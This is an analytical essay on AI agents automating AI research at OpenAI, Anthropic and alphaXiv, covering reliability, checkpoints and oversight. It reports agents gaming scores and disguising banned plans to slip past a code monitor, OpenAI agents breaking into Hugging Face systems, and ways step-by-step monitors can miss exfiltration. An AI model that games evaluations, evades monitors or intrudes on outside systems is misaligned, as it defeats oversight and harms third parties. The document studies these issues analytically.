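In 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that horizon curves cannot support this conclusion either, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

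### Failures that repeat

Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task, because

$$\left(2^{-t/T}\right)^2 = 2^{-2t/T}$$

This remains true when tasks have different half-lives, provided long tasks have the same mix of half-lives as short ones. Zhao applied the test to METR's data, pairing runs from different batches so that a shared technical fault would not make their results look more alike. For five frontier models on the original suite, pairs of runs succeeded together more often than a constant or falling failure rate would predict. On the larger suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

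One possible explanation is that the failure rate rises during a task. Another is that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Zhao suggests distinguishing between them by giving agents the same task at several lengths. The results would also help in choosing between one long-running agent and a series of short-lived ones. Replacing agents partway should help if they fail more often later on because their contexts have filled with old material. If they instead fail less often as they go on, an agent that has completed the early part is worth keeping.

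In METR's tests, GPT-5 often got the same result each time it tried a task. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have ended the same way only about 3 per cent of the time. Retrying a task with the same agent is therefore often useless.

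### When a check between steps pays

To see how reliability affects the value of boundaries, suppose the optimiser project has $n = 10$ steps of equal length, and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. In the unchecked version, the agent works through all ten steps, and the laboratory can then tell without any extra work whether the result is right. If it is wrong, the agent starts again from the beginning. In the checked version, something outside the agent inspects every step, always judges it correctly, and has the agent repeat a failed step until it succeeds. Each check takes as much work as $c$ steps.

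The expected amounts of work are

$$W_{\text{unchecked}} = \frac{n}{p^n}, \qquad W_{\text{checked}} = \frac{n(1+c)}{p}$$

so checking every step pays when

$$c < \frac{1}{p^{\,n-1}} - 1$$

If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, an unchecked run succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and the project takes 28.7 steps of work on average. Checking every step then reduces the total work if each check takes less than about 1.6 steps of work. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, an unchecked run succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the project takes 11.1 steps on average. Checking every step then reduces the total work only if each check takes less than about 0.1 steps of work.

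A laboratory can also check less often and send the agent back only to the last checkpoint. The table gives the expected work in steps, including the work of checking.

| Arrangement | 90% per step, check costs 0.5 | 90% per step, check costs 2 | 99% per step, check costs 0.5 | 99% per step, check costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 28.7 | 28.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Every five steps | 18.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 14.7 |
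| Every two steps | 15.4 | 24.7 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Every step | 16.7 | 33.3 | 15.2 | 30.3 |

With the less reliable agent, even checks that take a lot of work are worth having if they are far enough apart. With the more reliable one, when checks take this much work, the laboratory does best not to check until the end. A company that kept its old checks would then need more work for the same result than a rival that dropped them, which creates competitive pressure towards unified agents.

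In Ord's model, the first agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 6.6 steps and the second has one of 69. If horizons double every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier plot, that improvement takes about 14 months. But laboratories will probably also give better agents longer projects. If a project has 95 steps and the agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, checking every step is worthwhile again, provided each check takes less work than about 1.6 steps. Checks become unnecessary only if reliability improves faster than projects grow.

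The result also depends on the assumption that checks catch every error, and real checks miss some. If each check catches only 80 per cent of errors, and the agent gets 90 per cent of steps right, a project that passes all ten checks is still wrong about a fifth of the time. A check is then worth running only if it takes no more work than about 1.1 steps, down from 1.6.

The assumption that errors are detected at the end without extra work matters much more. Suppose nobody notices that a finished project is wrong until the laboratory has used its result, and the laboratory then loses the equivalent of 100 steps of work. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, an unchecked project takes 10 steps of work and has an expected loss of another 9.6. Perfect checks on every step would then be worthwhile if each took up to 0.94 steps of work, about ten times the earlier limit.

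Restarting may not help either, because METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that an agent may fail the same step every time. If one of the ten steps is like that, an unchecked agent could keep repeating the project and never succeed. Checking each step would identify the one to give to a person or a different model. Choosing adequate data may have been such a step in the shadow evaluations, since the agents used weak data or small experiments in both main runs and in the repeat with another model.

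Rising reliability therefore weakens the case for boundaries between services most where a program can detect failure and the agent can easily try again. It weakens the case much less for decisions like the one in the detector project, where the code ran and the agent reported its results honestly, but the conclusion did not follow from them.

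## How OpenAI and Anthropic use agents in their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic are direct competitors, and in 2026 both published figures on how much of their own research is done by agents. If competition rewards unified agents, these companies should feel the pressure early, because they can use their newest models before customers do and have plenty of research for them to do. Their figures are less reliable than those from a controlled experiment, because each company chose what to publish and what counted as success, and each used AI to classify at least some of the work.

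### OpenAI's research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set deadlines in October 2025 of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. It defines an "automated research intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

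That definition fits an AI service in Drexler's sense, since a person supplies the task and receives a result. It does not specify a success rate or require the system to work alone. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes OpenAI's broader goal for 2028, a system of many agents that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines as "a whole research lab in a data center". The system would work indefinitely, so it would no longer be a bounded service. Pachocki's phrase doesn't specify whether one agent would direct the research, since a lab can have several people in charge.

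### What the agents finish on their own

In November, OpenAI published an update called *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of this rise may have come from a change in the tasks. As Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) points out, OpenAI itself warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The effect could be large, because success varies so much between kinds of work:

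| Kind of work | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving trained models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring grew from 20 to 50 per cent of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 36 to 52 per cent even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI's September post reports that the use of agents for monitoring increased notably between January and August.

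Selection may also explain why the agents do so well on the longer tasks. With Ord's constant failure rate, agents that completed 46 per cent of three-hour tasks would complete about 21 per cent of six-hour tasks, well below the 35 per cent that OpenAI reports for its longer group. Researchers probably hand over a long task only when it looks suitable for an agent, so the figures are weak evidence of how an agent would do if it had to take on every task in a project.

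The uneven success rates also give OpenAI a reason to keep people at particular points in a project. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 58 per cent for analysis. If an agent had to launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the results, and the three outcomes were independent, it would get through all three without help only about 16 per cent of the time:

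$$0.35 \times 0.79 \times 0.58 \approx 0.16$$

If a person launched the run, the agent would complete the other two steps about 46 per cent of the time. So one weak step can justify a handoff, even in a project where an agent does most of the work. But this reason for a handoff will disappear if agents become as good at launching runs as at monitoring them.

Naam points out that progress at OpenAI looks much slower when agents are held to a higher standard of reliability. From June to October, the length of tasks that agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons would predict. A company deciding whether to stop checking its agents' work should give more weight to the 80 per cent standard than to a success rate of 46 per cent.

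### More agents for each researcher

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they did 3.1 agent-days of work (eight hours each) for every human workday. By October, they did 5.7 agent-days per researcher per calendar day, or about eight per workday for people who work five days a week. Infobae describes the October level as 11 times the level in May.

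Most of this growth comes from running agents in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. The counts in the September post include subagents, so sixteen agents could be one orchestrator with fifteen subagents or sixteen unrelated assistants. eWeek interprets the September figures in the second way, with agents working in parallel on bounded tasks while people decide what needs doing.

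Spending has risen just as quickly. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $11,000 and then $23,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers rather than its own costs, and a switch to a more expensive model would raise them even if the agents did no more work.

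OpenAI also asked 101 employees in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The questions were hypothetical, but a laboratory whose researchers value agents this highly will find it hard to withdraw them while its rivals keep theirs.

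That is pressure to use agents but not necessarily to merge them, since sixteen separate assistants could create it as easily as one unified researcher. Changes in how researchers get technical help are better evidence of merging. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where the questions went instead. Coding agents now seem to handle problems that researchers once had to hand off to infrastructure specialists, so a researcher can write and repair an experiment in the same session.

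### Who plans the research

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's categories of research work. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text from January to August. However, token counts can understate the importance of planning. An agent might use 200 tokens to switch methods and 200,000 to write the code that follows, so a decision that determined the whole experiment would be only 0.1 per cent of the agent's output.

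OpenAI says that people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its researchers also named the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the ideas they named, although models helped to implement them.

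The answers changed slightly for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

Even when Codex made suggestions, it was acting as a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person decided whether to use them. A model can supply more of the ideas without gaining authority over the research programme. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better at coming up with ideas for long, while others said that agents still lacked "research taste" and that their work needed close review before anyone scaled it up.

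### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures delegation by rating tasks in the company's own work on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale, rather than counting successes. According to Mint, Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records for the measurement.

In effect, the index adds up the shares of work that reach a chosen level:

$$A_k = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i \ge k]$$

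Here $w_i$ is task $i$'s share of the company's AI R&D, $a_i$ is the task's automation level, and the bracket equals 1 if the task reaches level $k$ and 0 otherwise. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share at level 4, where Claude "leads", rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The share at level 3 or above was more than 90 per cent.

The index can change suddenly because it counts only work that reaches a threshold level. In August, roughly two thirds of the work was at level 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction. If half of that moved up one level, Claude would "lead" almost 60 per cent of the work, though people would still supervise all of it. The index could rise this much while the services remained as separate as before, because it doesn't measure the connections between tasks.

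Anthropic acknowledged when it published the index that its own models had made the ratings. A model might rate a similar model's work too generously or accept a confident progress report without checking it. If the raters wrongly moved one in ten level-3 tasks up to level 4 and made no other mistakes, the true August figure would be about 19 per cent instead of 26. The same error rate would also have inflated the February figure, which was below 1 per cent, unless Claude was doing very little level-3 work then. The upward trend is therefore more credible than the exact percentage.

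About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked somewhat over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system analyses activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person.

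This supports Drexler's claim that monitoring can continue outside the research loop without slowing the research much. But a monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour may not flag a badly designed experiment, and people see very few of the transcripts. The system does not replace a researcher who checks whether a conclusion follows from the data.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an August 2026 experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic's models worked as agents, training other models to behave better without anyone choosing their next step. They tried to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, invented claims, flattery of the user's opinions, and obeying harmful requests. The models they trained were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

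Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated alignment researchers, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on the same failure for up to 48 hours. Each of them repeated these steps:

1. It read the survey and the current leaderboard, searched the web and ranked a few possible methods.
2. It described its first choice in a short paper, before seeing any results, and wrote the training program.
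3. A separate monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The approved program trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the result went to a forum that all five could read.

The agent then started again in a fresh session, with a file listing what it had tried and how well it had worked.

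For each test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean, $G = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_m)^{1/m}$, of the share of the possible improvement achieved on each of three to five tests. A method that achieved 80 per cent on two tests and zero on a third would score zero, while one that achieved 50 per cent on all three would score 50 per cent. This discouraged methods that worked on only one kind of question.

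The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, models trained with these methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged general ability, but their check could miss moderate damage. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every drop was within the statistical margin. A laboratory would want a larger test before using these methods in a product.

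The agents also tried to cheat with 39 of their 1,601 methods. In most cases they resubmitted essentially the same model, hoping for a lucky score. In other cases they copied the format of a test or disguised a banned plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Another test came closer to an AI system improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version had an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet could change only the data, not the training method.

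### Why the human comparison is not direct

Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers to propose methods for the same tests. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They spent up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers.

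However, the comparison is between the researchers' first attempts and the result of a long automated search. The agents could test a method, see its score and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. A researcher whose method failed because of a badly chosen learning rate, for example, had no chance to correct the rate.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so its score exaggerates how good it is. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of two points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about five points too high on average. Luck influenced the human scores much less, because there were only about four human ideas for each failure and Chen and colleagues trained each one three times. But luck cannot plausibly explain a difference as large as the one for deception.

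The agents are still cheaper. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost $128 over 6.4 hours, while eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour cost $1,200. These figures exclude the chips and the work of building the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

A second comparison is more useful for judging who should have authority. Agents started from the researchers' ideas in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores. On problems with a fast, automatic test, a company may gain little by having a person choose the first idea. But people had already selected the failure, the tests and the rules, and both groups of agents could read the same human-written literature.

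The agents' methods rarely differed much from that literature. For flattery, 98 per cent were versions of one published approach. Two additional runs accepted only ideas that an AI judge rated novel. The winning method did much better in open-ended conversations about power-seeking and worse in ones about flattery.

### Longer tasks and wider control

The company-wide figures and the alignment experiment measure different parts of what "merging" can mean.

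| Dimension | Company-wide figures | Automated alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| One model at every stage | Not measured | Opus 4.8 in the main roles, Sonnet 4.6 for the initial survey |
| Shared memory | Not measured | A common survey and forum, plus each agent's own file |
| Authority to choose the next step | Growing within delegated tasks | Yes, within one assigned problem |
| Persistence across projects | Not measured | Not tested; a normal run ends within 48 hours |
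| One objective trained end to end | Not measured | No; existing models work through a harness |

An agent that needs fewer interventions during a six-hour task has more authority within that task, but it may still stop at the end and wait for a person to choose the next task. To show that agents were taking over whole projects, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to report how many consecutive stages the same agent completed and who decided to move from each stage to the next.

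The alignment experiment gives some support for shared memory. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from the runs on flattery, the score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for much of the difference. More strikingly, the agents improved their methods for up to two days, although none kept a continuous context between sessions. They worked as peers, with no orchestrator assigning ideas.

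### OpenAI's pauses

An agent that can do more on its own can also cause more damage before anybody notices. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents. It then restored limited access and monitored whole sequences of actions. A monitor that checks each step separately may find nothing unusual when an agent reads a password file, compresses some data and opens a network connection. Monitors also have to check more history the longer an agent runs, a drawback of integration that short-lived services largely avoid.

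The larger interruption followed the discovery in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service in which its agents trained, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

On 7 August, preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions on that model. The following week, OpenAI gave models of Astra's class 59.2 per cent fewer chips for reinforcement learning. It gave other models 17.2 per cent more, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. If $A$ and $B$ are the original allocations to Astra-class and other models, then

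$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A$$

so $B$ was about 2.9 times $A$, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers moved to other work instead of leaving the chips idle. The restriction may have delayed Astra considerably, but much of OpenAI's research carried on.

A company can therefore restrict its most autonomous model without giving up all the benefits of automated research. Because it loses less by pausing a model for safety, it is more likely to do so. But pausing one model may do little to slow the company as a whole, since less capable agents can use the same computers.

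OpenAI also put more people into safety work. The time its researchers recorded spending on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, rising faster after the July incident. OpenAI announced further pauses in the autumn, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, the same day it published its update on research agents.

### Competition and calls for a slower pace

Leaders of both companies have said that the pace of development is dangerous. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI's September account of faster research appeared at almost the same time as an essay in which Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown.

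Competition makes it hard for either company to act alone. The Next Web reports that Anthropic argues a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, so it wants a global mechanism that others can verify. The responses to Amodei's essay show how difficult that would be. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that Altman thought companies could pace themselves, whereas Amodei wanted government rules.

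Similar pressures affect what research data the companies publish. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal records and published its findings on 5 November. Before publication, Anthropic removed much of the evidence. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Later that month, OpenAI published measurements of its progress in pretraining. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that the measurements would help competitors see where the company stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

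METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share applies to the increase above the old pace, the use of AI alone would have raised the pace to

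$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times its earlier level. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the interval and 2.4 at the top, and METR considers the 80 per cent figure itself very uncertain.

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI, and METR's central estimate is compatible with that. Anthropic estimated the overall acceleration at no less than 1.5 times in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

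Individual speed-ups look much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Amdahl's law would also predict a smaller gain for the company.

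METR learned from Anthropic's staff that AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish agreed that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic seems to have nearly doubled its pace while people still ran the research. A rival could gain a great deal by giving its researchers better assistants before it had to decide whether to put one agent in charge.

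## Nearly a thousand separate agents doing research together

A laboratory can also automate more of its research by adding agents, with none in charge of the others. Between 19 August and 12 November 2026, 35 laboratories tried this on alphaXiv. The Brown Institute's *alphaXiv* describes the site as normally a place for readers to discuss papers from arXiv, the largest open archive of preprints (papers released before peer review). During the trial, 936 agents published 936 studies, about 78 a week.

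According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, a report on iXBT, people chose the general directions, supplied the computing power and set budgets for using the models. The laboratories, some linked to Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich, also decided which models to use. The agents formed their own hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and wrote the papers.

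Much of the work was AI research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* lists post-training of language models, mechanistic interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) and the study of how agents do research. Each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication, so it had the scope of a unified research agent. However, a single study with a fixed theme and budget could still count as a service in Drexler's sense.

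The agents' independence is less certain. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories reported their own level of human involvement and that nobody has fully verified those reports. The organisers' paper, dated 19 November, has not been peer reviewed. All the studies were computational, so the agents never had to run a physical experiment.

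### How the agents helped and corrected each other

The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. They discussed hypotheses, criticised experimental plans and passed each other scripts and protocols. Some agents repeated their calculations after criticism. Each study came with its code and data, so other agents could check the results or reuse the code.

That was only about ten messages per agent, very few for a study that runs from literature review to finished paper. Most of the coordination must have happened within each agent's own work or through the papers and code that others had published.

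Agents in some of the chat rooms developed better norms than many human fields have. They commonly retracted mistaken claims before publication and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. One agent announced an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" and said it was posting immediately because others should know. Retracting a claim is probably easier for an agent than for a person, since the agent has no career to protect.

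But discussion did not make the research reliable. The organisers found that when agents judged manuscripts by their text alone, they often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the code. In the optimiser project, for example, a reviewer who read only the paper could see a description of equal tuning for both optimisers and miss that the program had retuned only the new one.

One laboratory responded in the final week by starting the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers examined the code as well as the text and reran experiments on the original data, which exposed flaws that reading had missed. The editor kept a public log of its mistakes.

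Báo Mới reports that testing important review comments by running the code and examining the data changed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. It is unclear from the report whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. Either way, judgements based on reading alone were wrong in about half of these cases. The rate across all 936 studies could be much lower, since flawed papers probably draw important objections more often.

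Rerunning every experiment would also roughly double the computing bill, so a laboratory might rerun only the experiments whose results it plans to use, or repeat a large experiment at a smaller scale.

### Blind scores from AI judges

The organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people. Two AI systems scored the papers out of 10 without being told who had written them.

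| Criterion | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The high scores for rigour are weak evidence of good experiments. The organisers describe the AI ratings of novelty and significance as based on text, and if the judges scored rigour the same way, they could have missed coding errors, as other AI reviewers did. A language model may also write the kind of careful, well-organised paper that another language model rates highly. News coverage of the experiment gives no scores from human reviewers. Human experts did grade the two papers in the shadow evaluations and rejected both.

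The 202 papers are also about a fifth of the output, so the averages describe the whole collection only if the sample was typical. The organisers have released the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and messages, so human specialists could now score some of the same papers and rerun the experiments.

The novelty scores differ by less than half a point, but the gap is much larger in a separate count of studies that introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting. Of the human papers, 89 per cent did so, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. The agents covered a similar range of topics but clustered around small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and minor variations on existing benchmarks. These are cheap to run and easy to score, so an agent with a limited budget may have had good reason to choose them.

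*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the projects based on human ideas higher. A proposal's novelty score may therefore be a poor guide to which project a laboratory should fund.

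### A hundred attempts at the same problem

Autoscience, a start-up in San Mateo, uses many agents in a simpler way. Its chief executive, Eliot Cowan, told R&D World that the company finds it "incredibly useful" to have 100 systems work independently towards one goal and keep the best results. He says this gives meaningfully better outcomes than a single attempt. The company also says its system won a silver medal in a competition with 3,300 teams on Kaggle, a site that ranks entries by a numerical score. These are Autoscience's own claims, and the medal does not show how much running 100 systems contributed.

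The agents need almost no coordination because none of them depends on another's work. They can start from the same instructions and run without communicating. The laboratory only has to compare their results at the end, so the value it gets from the computing depends on how well it does this.

Suppose the true quality of the attempts follows a bell curve, and the laboratory picks the attempt with the highest measured score. On average, the winner's true quality exceeds that of a typical attempt by

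$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

standard deviations. Here $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, and $r$ is the size of the random measurement error relative to the real differences between attempts.

| Measurement error | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| As large as the real differences | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| Three times as large | 0.49 | 0.79 |

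With the largest error, the attempt selected from 100 is on average slightly worse than the best of three selected with a perfect measure, which averages 0.85. A laboratory in that position should probably pay for a better test before it buys more attempts.

Cheating is a worse problem than random error because it becomes more likely with more agents. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way to inflate its score, at least one of 100 independent agents will find one about 63 per cent of the time. That agent may well have the highest score, in which case the laboratory will select it.

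Independent attempts therefore suit tasks such as making a program faster, where a computer can measure the result and people can protect the test from changes. They suit research papers much less. If 5 of 100 papers were good and the laboratory used a reviewer with the same error rates as Sakana's automated one, the reviewer would pass about four of the good papers and 49 of the other 95.

Letting the agents discuss the results does not easily solve this problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites evidence that teams of agents performed worse than their best member. Keeping only the best member's work would avoid that loss, but a team that could reliably identify its best member would have little difficulty choosing the right answer.

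Cowan compares the hundred attempts with a single one. As in the controlled tests of small teams, a fairer comparison would be with one agent that has the same total budget. That agent could learn from its failed attempts instead of repeating them.

### Publishing instead of merging

Unlike Autoscience's agents, the alphaXiv agents worked on many questions and could use each other's results. This arrangement looks a lot like the loosely connected research groups in Drexler's account, except that each agent did the work of a whole group.

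| | Orchestrator with subagents | Independent attempts | Community of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | The orchestrator assigns the pieces | One problem for everyone | Each agent chooses within a theme |
| Communication during the work | Instructions and reports | None needed | Messages, shared code and papers |
| Use of the results | The orchestrator combines them | The laboratory keeps the best | Agents publish them for others to use |
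| Main difficulty | Coordination overhead | A trustworthy measure | Duplication and sorting |

Publication keeps communication manageable as the number of agents grows. A group of 936 agents has 437,580 possible pairs, too many for every agent to keep every other agent informed. With a common archive, each agent writes one paper and reads the few that concern it. If each reads ten, there are 9,360 readings in total. An agent doesn't have to be running when another agent uses its result.

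This allows the work within each study to become more integrated while the number of separate agents grows. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 studies and divides each among six services, with five handoffs per study. If one agent can do a whole study, 500 handoffs disappear, but the laboratory still has 100 separate agents. It can use the time it saves to start more studies, which adds more agents. Competition could reward both changes without favouring a single agent that runs the laboratory.

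The alphaXiv experiment shows that separate agents working together can produce hundreds of complete studies. To show that this arrangement has a competitive advantage, researchers would have to compare it with laboratories that divide each study among services and with a single system that plans all the studies together, giving each the same models and budget. They could also prevent some agents from reading the others' work to test whether the community contributed much to the 936 papers, since it might have contributed little.

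Publication works less well when studies depend closely on each other, as in the earlier example of choosing an architecture and a learning rate. A laboratory preparing a large training run has to make many separately published changes work together, so it needs a person or an agent who can see all of them. Separate studies may produce the candidate changes, but combining them favours a more unified design.

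Other groups are building similar communities. The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers create social network for AI scientists to collaborate* describes ClawInstitute, where agents propose ideas, criticise each other's reasoning and use scientific tools to test claims. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a simulated laboratory in which agents share code and write papers together while competing for credit and resources. The laboratory's designers built it because records of agents working on isolated tasks don't include this behaviour.

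The simulation saves each researcher's full sequence of actions as data for developing models. If training on this data works, one model could learn every role while its copies continue to work as separate researchers. The agents would then cooperate better, which would weaken one of the reasons for merging them.

### Duplicated topics and unread papers

Agents that choose their own questions can waste effort by choosing the same ones. Suppose there are 1,000 questions worth studying and each of 936 agents picks one at random. Together they will study about 608 different questions. If half the agents instead pick from the same 50 familiar questions, and the rest pick from the other 950, the number falls to about 420.

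Some repetition is useful, because a second study can confirm or overturn the first. But agents benefit only if they know about each other's results. The alphaXiv agents preferred to cite work from their own group, which suggests that findings did not spread as freely as the common platform allowed. A paper also appears too late to help an agent that has already started the same experiment. Announcing plans in a chat room would help, but it would give agents more messages to read.

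People then had to sort through the papers and decide which results deserved attention. At two hours each, reading all 936 papers would take one researcher 1,872 hours, or about 47 working weeks. If a fifth of them contain something new, as in the organisers' count, the researcher would spend about ten hours reading for each new idea, which could still be wrong or unimportant.

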